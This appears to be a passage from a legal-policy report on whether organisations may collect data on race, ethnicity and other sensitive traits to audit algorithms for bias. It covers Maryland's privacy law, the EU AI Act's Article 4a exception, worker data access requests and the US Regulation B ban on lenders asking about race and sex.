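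As in the companies, caution at the agencies added to the effect of the law. In an earlier survey of 79 respondents at federal agencies, 47 said statutes against data sharing made it hard to link records, but 66 blamed regulations and policies. The Privacy Act has exceptions for statistical research and for uses compatible with the original purpose. Neither mentions bias, and agencies tend to read unclear rules conservatively. Gupta and colleagues propose an explicit exception for bias assessments and a faster way to add a standard question about race to government forms. Neither change would fix the outdated computer systems and lack of staff that the researchers also found.

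President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it no longer directs agencies to measure disparities. Two months later, Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with each other more freely, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud.

### Maryland's strict necessity rule

Some American states now require companies to minimise the data they collect. The strictest law is the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024). Under the Act, a company may not collect, process or share sensitive data, such as data on race, unless strictly necessary to provide a specific product or service the consumer requested. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this limit applies even if the consumer consents.

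Maryland's statute restricts auditors more than Article 5 of the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, a company can name auditing as one of its purposes and then show what data the audit needs. Maryland's statute limits the purpose to providing what the consumer requested, and a consumer who orders groceries has not requested a bias audit.

The Act exempts a company's "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination", but in the codified text on Counsel Stack this exemption applies to the rule against using personal data to discriminate, not to the separate rule on sensitive data. An online shop that recorded customers' race to test its pricing model could use the exemption if accused of discrimination, but not if accused of collecting sensitive data.

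The shop might still have an argument. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 541* requires companies to assess processing that presents a heightened risk to consumers, including profiling with a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact. It also permits processing needed to comply with other laws, to prepare for a legal claim, or for internal operations that consumers would reasonably expect. Legislators probably did not want companies to assess disparate impact without the data that would reveal it. But none of the general exceptions mentions bias testing, and a cautious lawyer may well advise against relying on them.

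Many audits fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover data about employees or job applicants, and it exempts the insurance business and much of the data used in credit reports. The problem mainly affects shops, online platforms and other consumer services.

Other states are less strict. The Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *Data minimization language across S.71 (draft 2.3), Connecticut, Maryland, and California* (2026) shows that Connecticut lets a company process sensitive data if the person consents and the processing is reasonably necessary for the company's own purposes. Vermont considered a draft as strict as Maryland's law. The version its governor signed in June 2026 instead requires consent and reasonable necessity, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Green Mountains, Red Flags*. These laws change quickly. Maryland was among three states that passed significant amendments in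 2026, as Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz report in *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities* (2026).

Connecticut also gives companies a reason to test for bias, because both evidence of such testing and the lack of it are relevant to a discrimination claim under state law. This partly answers the lawyers in the interviews who feared that an audit would only create evidence against the company, since a company that never tested may now have to explain why.

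### The case for collecting less

One reason to collect little personal data is that governments have used it against people who had no reason to fear giving it at the time. Most of the population registers that the Nazis used were built for ordinary administration. The Dutch register recorded religion, and historians say this is part of the reason the Nazis murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, the highest share in western Europe. Even totals can be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau told the army how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped the army round them up for internment.

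Governments can also misuse data in peacetime. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the country's tax administration had unlawfully processed the nationality of people who claimed childcare benefits. The tax administration had used nationality in a model that selected claims for closer checks, and in searches for organised fraud. It had also kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens years after it should have deleted those records. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. Nationality is not a special category under Article 9, so only the GDPR's ordinary rules restricted its use.

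Many people in the groups an audit is meant to help distrust whoever asks for their data. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found high mistrust of government, particularly among marginalised groups, and report that tax experts expect questions about race on the tax form to make some people less willing to file. Companies face similar suspicion. When a social media platform asked users whether they would share more demographic information to improve its search results, the users wanted to know what it would then stop showing them. Some practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues were not confident that their own employers would keep fairness data from being used for other purposes.

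Such suspicion can be reasonable. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of some taxpayers, many of whom had filed their taxes on the understanding that the agency would keep their data confidential.

The sample-size formula gives another reason to limit data collection. An auditor can take a small sample of the majority, but may have to record almost every available member of a group that makes up 3% of applicants. These people often have the most to lose from being on a list, and they may get nothing in return. During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of collecting racial data argued that, without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, the figures would mainly help people blame disadvantaged communities for their own illnesses.

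One reply is that refusing to record a protected attribute protects people from misuse of the record but not from a model that discriminates through proxies. A refusal also does not always keep the attribute out of the files. In one case, an official guessed the race of farmers and recorded it.

Sometimes the data help. One health care organisation found that its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language information about the illness, which the organisation could fix. It would not have found this disparity if it had deleted the field for spoken language.

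Controlling who sees the data can also partly address the worry about misuse. Gupta and colleagues recommend giving access only to the office doing the assessment, which should be separate from the people who decide claims. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could study data on race that the officials who choose whose taxes to audit never see. This separation would address the problem in the Dutch tax case well, since the organisation that held the data on nationality also used them to select people for investigation. It would be weak protection against the misuse of population registers, because a government willing to persecute people can abolish the separation.

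An auditor can reduce that danger by recording group membership for a sample, calculating the rates and then deleting the labels, so that no permanent list exists. A less precise measurement also helps, because an audit that only needs to detect gaps of 10 points requires 336 people per group instead of 1,344.

Advocacy groups mostly want more data. Almost all of the 531 comments on Biden's order called for more collection, more sharing or more detailed statistics, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned against using privacy as a "red herring". But most of the comments came from organisations, and the many farmers who left the question about race blank may have felt differently.

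On balance, the case for restraint is convincing when it applies to permanent, named records of ethnicity that decision-makers can consult. It is much less convincing for a temporary sample held by someone else, particularly when there is already evidence of a problem and someone has the power to fix it.

### Access requests as an audit tool

Data protection law also helps auditors, because it gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes how workers have used this right to find out how software manages them. Six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both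 companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown that a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Uber had not heard the drivers, and had not shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to overrule the software.

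Such requests are better at revealing how a system works than at measuring bias. Each one returns a single person's data, and detecting a gap of 5 percentage points can take over a thousand people per group. But if enough drivers pooled their files and added their own ethnicity, they could test for bias without the company needing to hold that information. Early deletion makes this harder, because a company can't disclose data it no longer has.

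Users' right to access the data a company holds about them can also discourage the company from auditing itself. A participant in the interviews by Andrus and colleagues said it was unclear whether a company that infers its users' race must disclose the inference when they ask for their data. The researchers think this uncertainty may make companies more reluctant to infer anything. In Connecticut, residents' access requests can now cover inferences about them, according to Morgan Lewis' *US State Consumer Privacy Law Update* (2026).

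The right of access may become narrower in Europe. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that could let an organisation resist a request made for purposes other than data protection. The package was still before the European Parliament in November 2026. The Commission says it would simplify the rules and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases, including those of Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results.

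This is a trade union body's prediction about a text that may still change. But it is plausible, because a driver who asks how a platform sets fares is often also preparing for a dispute about pay, and the company could use the dispute as a reason to refuse the request.

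## The EU exception for detecting and correcting bias

Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, allows organisations to process special category data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim, and the organisation must meet six conditions. The article has been in force since 27 July 2026 and replaced a narrower exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, Article 10(5) of the original 2024 Act.

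High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a public benefit, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it professionally. Under the 2024 Act, a recruiter could rely on Article 10(5) if it had built its own screening model, which made it a provider, but not if it had bought the same model, which made it only a deployer.

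### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, already contained a similar exception. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that only providers could use it, and only for high-risk systems. The draft required "appropriate safeguards" such as pseudonymisation or encryption, as quoted by van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius. In a presentation, van Bekkum (2023) asked who would decide what was appropriate. By then, a compromise text in the European Parliament had more detailed requirements. Organisations would have to use anonymised or synthetic data where possible, document why they needed sensitive data, and not pass those data to third parties. The six conditions in the 2024 Act include similar requirements.

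As van Bekkum explains, Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias and take measures to correct it, and Article 10(5) let them collect the sensitive data they needed to do so. *It's complicated* (2025) calls this an example of a right that the Act grants to providers, which discussions of the Act's burdens often overlook. Providers of other systems had no such right. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), they had to either give up testing for bias on sensitive attributes or argue that their own products were high-risk.

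On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed opening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and lowering the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package, whose separate amendments to the GDPR are still pending.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the wider scope but insisted on strict limits, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. A summary on Mondaq reports that they wanted the processing allowed only where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

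The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that governments disagreed about how narrow the exception should be. The draft they discussed in February 2026 restored "strictly necessary", which the Netherlands welcomed. Sweden wanted to remove "strictly" again, arguing that other safeguards already protected the data and that undetected bias could do people more harm. France objected to limiting the wider exception to serious kinds of bias because it thought this would discourage preventive testing. Ireland asked how anyone could meet the strict test for a system that was not high-risk.

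The final text kept "strictly necessary". It also gave an example that partly answers Ireland's point: tools that assess applications for public permits or licences can keep certain groups from using public services. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

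Moving the exception from Article 10 to a different chapter of the Act also made it available sooner, because the same reform postponed the main duties in Article 10's chapter, which covers high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How the exception satisfies the GDPR

The GDPR's public-interest exception, Article 9(2)(g), requires a proportionate EU or national law with specific safeguards. Recital 9, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shows how Article 4a is meant to meet these requirements. It states that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination and other harm. The regulation is the required EU law, and the six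 conditions are the safeguards.

This confirms van Bekkum's reading of the old exception, but a recital is not binding, and the EU Court of Justice could still decide that the wider exception is disproportionate. The rest of the GDPR also applies, including Article 6, which requires a legal ground. A recruiter can usually rely on its legitimate interests. A public authority can't do so for its official tasks, so a licensing office would have to show that checking for bias is part of its public task.

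### The six conditions

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet all six conditions in its first paragraph:

- **(a) Other data would not be effective.** The recruiter must first consider anonymised, synthetic and other less sensitive data. If anonymous headcounts are enough, as they may be for selection rates, it has no right to create a file of each applicant's ethnicity. It has a better case if it wants error rates. Estimating ethnicity from surnames is not a way to satisfy this condition, since the estimates are probably special category data too.
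- **(b) Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy.** These must include state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation, so a written policy is not enough. The recruiter could store ethnicity under random codes in a separate system that cannot export records to the hiring managers' software.
- **(c) The organisation controls and documents access.** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the conditions into a checklist, asks whether logs record every access, so that the company can detect unauthorised viewing.
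- **(d) No other party receives or sees the data.**
- **(e) The organisation deletes the data** when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The checklist asks for a defined retention period and a verifiable log of deletions. An audit that finds no bias leaves nothing to correct, so only the retention period then applies. Poland proposed requiring deletion as soon as the data were no longer necessary. The final article does not include this, though the GDPR's storage limitation has much the same effect.
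- **(f) The organisation records its reasons.** It must explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked. The checklist suggests naming the exact purpose, such as comparing a model's accuracy across ethnic groups.

Strict necessity also limits how many people an audit may cover. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes four times as many people as detecting a gap of 10 points. A recruiter that suspects only a large disparity would struggle to justify the larger sample. But Article 4a gives no figures, and Portugal complained during the negotiations that companies would not know which measures were adequate or how to prove compliance to a regulator.

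### Who can use the exception, and for which biases

| Organisation | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes, under paragraph 1 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | Yes, under paragraph 2 |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | No | Yes, under paragraph 2 |
| Outside auditor, researcher or journalist | No | No |

The case for including deployers is strong, because a deployer can create a disparity that the provider never sees. Suppose a vendor's model scores applicants, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below group A's. If one recruiter's cut-off lets through 50% of group A, it lets through 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.84. If another recruiter's cut-off lets through only 5% of group A, it lets through 3.25% of group B, a ratio of 0.65. The same model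 passes the four-fifths test at one company and fails it at the other. The vendor may have tested the model carefully without knowing what cut-off its customers would choose.

Paragraph 2 covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. An organisation doesn't have to prove a bias exists before collecting the data, since the paragraph refers to "possible biases". This makes the EU exception more useful for a first audit than the Dutch rule on countries of birth, which requires an employer to show that a group is at a disadvantage.

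The paragraph emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, a model that sends food inspectors mainly to immigrants' restaurants will lead them to record more violations there, and training on those records may then reinforce the model's original predictions.

The developer of a chatbot could use the exception to test whether the model gives worse advice to people who mention their religion. The developer could probably test for political bias too. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the EU's equality directives do not protect political opinions, but paragraph 2 also covers harm to fundamental rights. The developer of a music app would have a much weaker case for testing whether it recommends slightly worse songs to one ethnic group.

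The exception lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias, but paragraph 2 expressly creates no obligation to test for it. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but not before December 2027. Even then, under the final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will generally not apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

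### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

Under condition (d), special category data may not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", but the article does not define "other parties". The condition may therefore rule out access by outside auditors, whom people may reasonably trust more than a company that audits itself.

The answer depends partly on whether processors count as "other parties". Under the GDPR, a processor is an organisation, such as a cloud storage company, that handles data for another on its instructions. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, and "other parties" could exclude them too. If it doesn't, a small recruiter can't keep the data with its usual cloud company, even though that may be the most secure place for it. A recital in the 2024 Act also says that providers may use outside compliance services to meet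 the data governance requirements.

On the other hand, lawmakers wrote "other parties" rather than "third parties". "Otherwise accessed" is also very broad, and courts read exceptions to Article 9 narrowly. A processor is probably not an "other party", but a cautious lawyer could advise otherwise. The data protection authorities and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. These could resolve the question.

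Even if processors are allowed to see the data, an independent auditor may not be. A processor must follow its client's instructions, so an auditor's claim to see the data weakens as it becomes more independent. An auditor that decides for itself which groups to compare, and why, is a controller under the GDPR and therefore an "other party" on either reading.

One way around this is for the auditor to write the test and the company's staff to run it. The auditor then receives only the totals for each group, and no individual's ethnicity leaves the company. However, the auditor has to trust that the staff ran the right code on the complete file.

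Condition (d) applies only to data processed under Article 4a, so a company could also avoid it by collecting the data under a different exception. If people give valid consent to share their ethnicity with a named auditor, the condition does not prevent the company from sharing it, although job applicants' consent is often invalid. Data on sex and age are not special category data, so a company can give them to an auditor under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

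Article 4a doesn't help a journalist who wants to investigate the recruiter's model. The journalist is neither a provider nor a deployer, and the recruiter may not hand over its file. The journalist could ask applicants to volunteer their own data, or rely on the exemptions for journalism that the GDPR requires member states to provide.

Condition (d) has no exception for regulators, but lawmakers probably did not mean to deny them access to the data. Data protection authorities still have the power under the GDPR to obtain personal data from an organisation they are investigating. Article 74 of the AI Act also gives market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with the law, access to the datasets that providers used to develop high-risk systems.

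Equality bodies, the public bodies that fight discrimination, are in a weaker position. They can obtain documents that companies must keep under the AI Act, but since the reform they have to request them through the market surveillance authority. The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people, warns in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that this could delay or filter their requests. The reform does not affect any powers that equality bodies have under other laws. But the documents may show only the company's reasons and results. To check a selection rate by recalculating it, an equality body needs the group labels, which the company may already have deleted, as condition (e) requires to protect the people in the data.

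### Auditing again after the data are gone

Condition (e) requires the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but it can't know whether the correction worked until it tests the new model. The sensible reading is that correction includes this test, so the recruiter can keep the labels until the test is done.

Next year, the recruiter needs labels for a new group of applicants. Article 4a permits this if the new collection is also strictly necessary. But comparing two separate audits is imprecise, because chance affects both measurements. To detect a change of δ in the gap between groups, the recruiter needs twice as many people as it needs to detect a gap of that size in a single audit:

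people needed per group in each audit ≈ 32p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

At selection rates around 30%, detecting a change of 5 percentage points requires 2,688 people per group in each audit. If the recruiter had kept last year's labelled applications, it could run the old and new models on the same people, and only those with different outcomes under the two models would affect the result. If outcomes differ for 10% of each group, about 630 people per group are enough. Deleting labels early can therefore lead a company to collect sensitive data from more people.

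*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the rule assumes a company will briefly bring in sensitive data, measure the bias and delete the data. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, need continuing checks. A company could run these by collecting labels from a small new sample every few months and deleting the previous labels. Article 4a doesn't limit the number of audits or set a maximum retention period. But it allows sensitive data to be processed only "exceptionally", and a regulator might reasonably doubt that permanent monitoring is exceptional.

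### Criminal records

Article 4a does not cover criminal records, which fall under Article 10 of the GDPR. A private company that audits a tool for predicting reoffending therefore needs separate legal authority to process those records.

A police force is in a better position, because it already holds criminal records and processes them under a different law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Recital 9 is meant to bring Article 4a into line with that directive as well. The directive allows special category data to be processed only where strictly necessary, so the Commission's plan to require only necessity would have left police forces with two tests. To solve this, Sweden proposed applying the lower test to police forces too.

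### When correction becomes training

To correct a bias, a developer often has to retrain the model, for example by giving more weight to past applicants from group B who did well in the job. This requires group labels during training, although the finished model never receives them. Lawmakers evidently expected this, because the revised Article 10 applies the conditions in Article 4a to training data as well as testing data.

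How the exception applies is less clear when correcting a bias requires a lot of new sensitive data. Suppose a speech recognition system gets 5% of words wrong for most people and 30% wrong for people whose disability affects their speech. The obvious remedy is to train it on recordings of such people. This corrects a bias, but it also gives the company a better product made from data about people's health. EDF argues that companies could use such data, including recordings of atypical speech and videos of sign language, without giving people a real choice or fair compensation.

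The article permits only what is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so a company should be able to point to a particular disparity, or at least good reason to suspect one, and should stop using the data once it has fixed the problem. It could not keep the recordings to develop a voice-cloning product. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* concludes that, in a similar scenario, a company would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR by collecting sensitive data to correct a recruitment model and then using them for other purposes.

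Deletion is also harder after training, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Article 4a doesn't mention this problem. If someone could recover a person's voice from the model, it would be hard to argue that the company had deleted it, even if the company had deleted the recordings.

Some corrections don't fit the exception. A recruiter that sets a different cut-off for each ethnic group needs to know the ethnicity of every new applicant, so it can never finish the correction and delete the data. Using different cut-offs may also be unlawful discrimination.

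### The dispute over the wider exception

In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, argue that Article 4a could make it normal to use special category data in AI development. Any employer, shop or public office that uses an AI system can now invoke the exception, and it initially judges for itself whether using the data is necessary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly warns that providers might interpret the earlier proposal's conditions inconsistently or to suit themselves, but notes that they also risk large fines.

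EDRi and its partners also object that pseudonymisation protects detailed data poorly, citing research in which AI tools easily re-identified people. This is a good reason to require other safeguards as well, which Article 4a does. Access controls and early deletion matter more than pseudonymisation, because the recruiter can usually match the codes to names anyway. Pseudonymisation mainly prevents casual misuse and reduces the damage from a leak.

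EDF agrees that organisations must find and correct bias against disabled people. Its main complaint is that Article 4a doesn't require people's consent. A company could estimate people's ethnicity or disability without asking them. EDF also reports that more than 80 children's, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from the article. The final text has no such exclusion.

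Requiring consent would give people more control but bring back the refusals that can hide a disparity. A right to object is a reasonable compromise. The GDPR provides one when a company relies on its legitimate interests, though the company can override an objection on compelling grounds.

The exception also has supporters. CIPL (2025), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, wants the law to recognise the role of sensitive data in detecting bias and to regulate how organisations use it. EDF says that industry was the main force behind the change. But Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the data protection authorities also accepted that this processing may be necessary in some cases.

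The critics' best argument, made by EDRi and its partners, is that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse in systems that are not high-risk, because these systems escape most of the AI Act's requirements. During the negotiations, Austria also argued that product safety authorities were unsuited to enforcing a data protection rule that could apply to almost any company with software, and proposed supervision under the GDPR's framework instead. Lawmakers did not add this proposal to the article.

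Data protection authorities can still investigate these systems under the GDPR. But condition (f) only requires a company to keep its reasons for collecting sensitive data in its own records, and Article 4a doesn't require it to tell a regulator that it has started. The regulator may learn of the collection only after a complaint, an inspection or a leak.

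## The American ban on asking borrowers about race and sex

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars American lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex for most kinds of credit. This rule is narrower than Article 9 of the GDPR, a general ban on holding data about characteristics such as race and religion, which has no American equivalent. Because of Regulation B, lenders that offer car loans, credit cards and personal loans usually have no reliable record of their applicants' race or sex.

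Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for most of the regulation in 2011.

### What a lender may ask

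Section 1002.5 of Regulation B generally prohibits a lender from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The theory is that a lender can't use what it doesn't know. This made most sense when applications arrived on paper and a loan officer who had never met the applicant might not know these things, but a model can infer them from postcodes and spending.

The section restricts only how lenders gather information. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.5*, notes that a separate section governs how they use it. A lender may therefore estimate race from names and addresses, as the online platform in the study by Coots and colleagues could.

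Section 1002.5 does not ban lenders from asking applicants' age, and lenders usually know their dates of birth. A credit card company can therefore check whether its model gives older people lower limits, but it can't ask applicants their sex to run the same check for women. In 2019, several Apple Card users complained that women were getting much lower limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex, but a lender without that information can still discriminate through proxies. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

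The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, lists several exceptions to Regulation B's ban in its examiners' manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*. They include monitoring that the law requires, orders from a court or enforcement agency, and special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. A lender that runs such a programme may ask about the characteristic that makes someone eligible. Since July 2026, however, for-profit lenders may no longer base eligibility on race, colour, national origin or sex, so this exception no longer lets them ask about those characteristics.

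### What mortgage data reveal

For mortgages, federal law requires lenders to collect data on race and sex that it otherwise forbids them to collect. CFPB (2017) describes two such requirements. Regulation B itself makes lenders collect this information from applicants for certain loans secured on a home, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes many lenders both collect and report it. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they do so in person, the lender must record their ethnicity, race and sex based on their appearance or surname. The Department of Agriculture banned its own staff from doing much the same.

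The government publishes most of these data loan by loan, so anyone can calculate a lender's selection rates by race. Explaining why the rates differ is harder. For many years the data omitted credit histories, so lenders could say that these accounted for the gap. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing details from lenders in their area. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Munnell, Tootell and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic applicants were still about 8 percentage points more likely to be turned down than white applicants with similar finances.

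Lenders now report far more about each application, including credit scores, which the government doesn't publish. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used the confidential data and found that differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in denials. Risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. The two studies cover different places and decades, so they don't prove that discrimination fell by a particular amount, but people who disagree about mortgage discrimination can at least use the same data.

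Much less is known about other kinds of credit. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that most of the research was on small businesses. These studies suggested that lenders refused Black-owned firms more often than white-owned firms with similar risks, or charged them more. But the studies relied mainly on a Federal Reserve survey of business owners, which couldn't show what any particular lender was doing. Regulators told GAO that without data on race they had to use slow and possibly unreliable methods to decide which lenders to examine.

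In *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (2023), Butler, Mayer and Weston got around the problem for car loans by matching credit bureau records to mortgage disclosure data, which gave them the race of car buyers who had also applied for a mortgage. Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get a car loan than white applicants with similar credit, and those who got one paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points higher. The best evidence on car loans exists because another law made mortgage lenders ask about race. It leaves out people who have never applied for a mortgage, who are probably poorer on average.

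### Why the Federal Reserve kept the ban

In 1999 the Federal Reserve proposed to let lenders ask applicants for any kind of credit about their race and sex. The Federal Reserve Board (2003) kept the ban in its final revision of Regulation B.

Supporters of lifting the ban argued that lenders could check their own decisions and regulators could find discrimination they were missing. According to GAO's 2008 report, the Federal Reserve objected mainly that some lenders might use the information to discriminate, and that voluntary data might be of little use because each lender would collect them differently.

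The objection about misuse is reasonable, but mortgage lenders had by then been recording race for years. If collection alone led to widespread misuse, there should be evidence of it in mortgage lending. Lenders can also reduce the danger without a ban on the question, for example by hiding the answers from whoever approves the loans.

Lenders should not be ranked by figures they collect voluntarily, because the data may be inconsistent and lenders with something to hide would probably not collect any. Inconsistency between lenders matters much less when a lender audits itself, because comparing its own Black and white applicants requires only that it treat both groups' answers the same way.

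Even without the ban, collection would have been voluntary, and lenders that feared lawsuits could still have chosen not to ask. GAO described a stronger option of requiring lenders to collect the data for other kinds of credit, as they do for mortgages. This would cost lenders money, and they might pass the cost on to borrowers. Requiring lenders to keep the data for regulators but not publish it would cost less, but would not help outside researchers.

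### Testing in confidence

The 2003 revision made one exception, for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance with the Act. The lender may ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but it must tell them why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that it may not discriminate on the basis of their answer or refusal.

The exception builds on a legal privilege, a right to keep information out of investigations and lawsuits. Congress created the privilege in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) put it into Regulation B. The current text, the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, sets two main conditions. The lender must design and use the test specifically to check its compliance with the Act, and the test must create information the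 lender could not get from its loan files or similar records.

Typical self-tests use surveys of applicants, or pairs of actors with similar finances and different races who ask the same branch for a loan. Reanalysing existing records doesn't count. The effect on a bias audit depends on where the group labels come from:

- A car lender asks applicants their race in a voluntary survey and compares approval rates. The answers are new information, so they and the analysis are probably privileged, though the loan files are not.
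- A car lender estimates race from the names and addresses in its files. It has created nothing that it could not derive from those files, so the analysis is probably not privileged.
- A mortgage lender compares approval rates using the data it reports to the government. The commentary says expressly that this is not a self-test.

The most convenient audits therefore get the least protection. A lender can still claim the ordinary confidentiality of its lawyers' work, depending on how the lawyers were involved.

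If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the privilege also requires the lender to correct the likely cause and assess how far the problem extends. When the test identifies an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused, the remedy may include offering the loan and paying compensation. If someone challenges the privilege, a judge may read the documents to decide whether the correction was good enough.

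Some facts are never confidential, including whether a lender ran a self-test, what method it used and what period it covered. Once a court has found a violation, it can use the results to set the penalty. The privilege also doesn't apply to a case brought only under a state's fair lending law, although the lender can ask the court to limit who sees the results.

The lender may show the results to an outside auditor it has hired. But it loses the privilege if it discloses any part of them to the public, an applicant or a government agency, or uses them to defend itself. A lender that finds no disparity therefore can't tell the public without losing the privilege. New York City's rule for hiring tools does almost the opposite, requiring audit results to be public.

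It is often legally safer for a lender not to ask about race and sex. The exception gives some protection to lenders that already want to find out, but little incentive to others.

### The April 2026 rule

The ban on asking was written for a law under which lenders could also be liable for disparate impact. For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to decisions about who is creditworthy. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April and effective since 21 July, replaces that sentence with one stating that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

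The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Court gave great weight to the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which it read as referring to effects. The phrase extends the Fair Housing Act's ban beyond refusing to sell or rent a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other grounds, so the CFPB concludes that it covers disparate treatment alone.

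Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Their better argument is that the Court's 2015 judgment also recognised disparate impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. That section has no phrase about effects and reads much like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB replies that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate impact liability, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar exemption. Both readings are plausible, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's.

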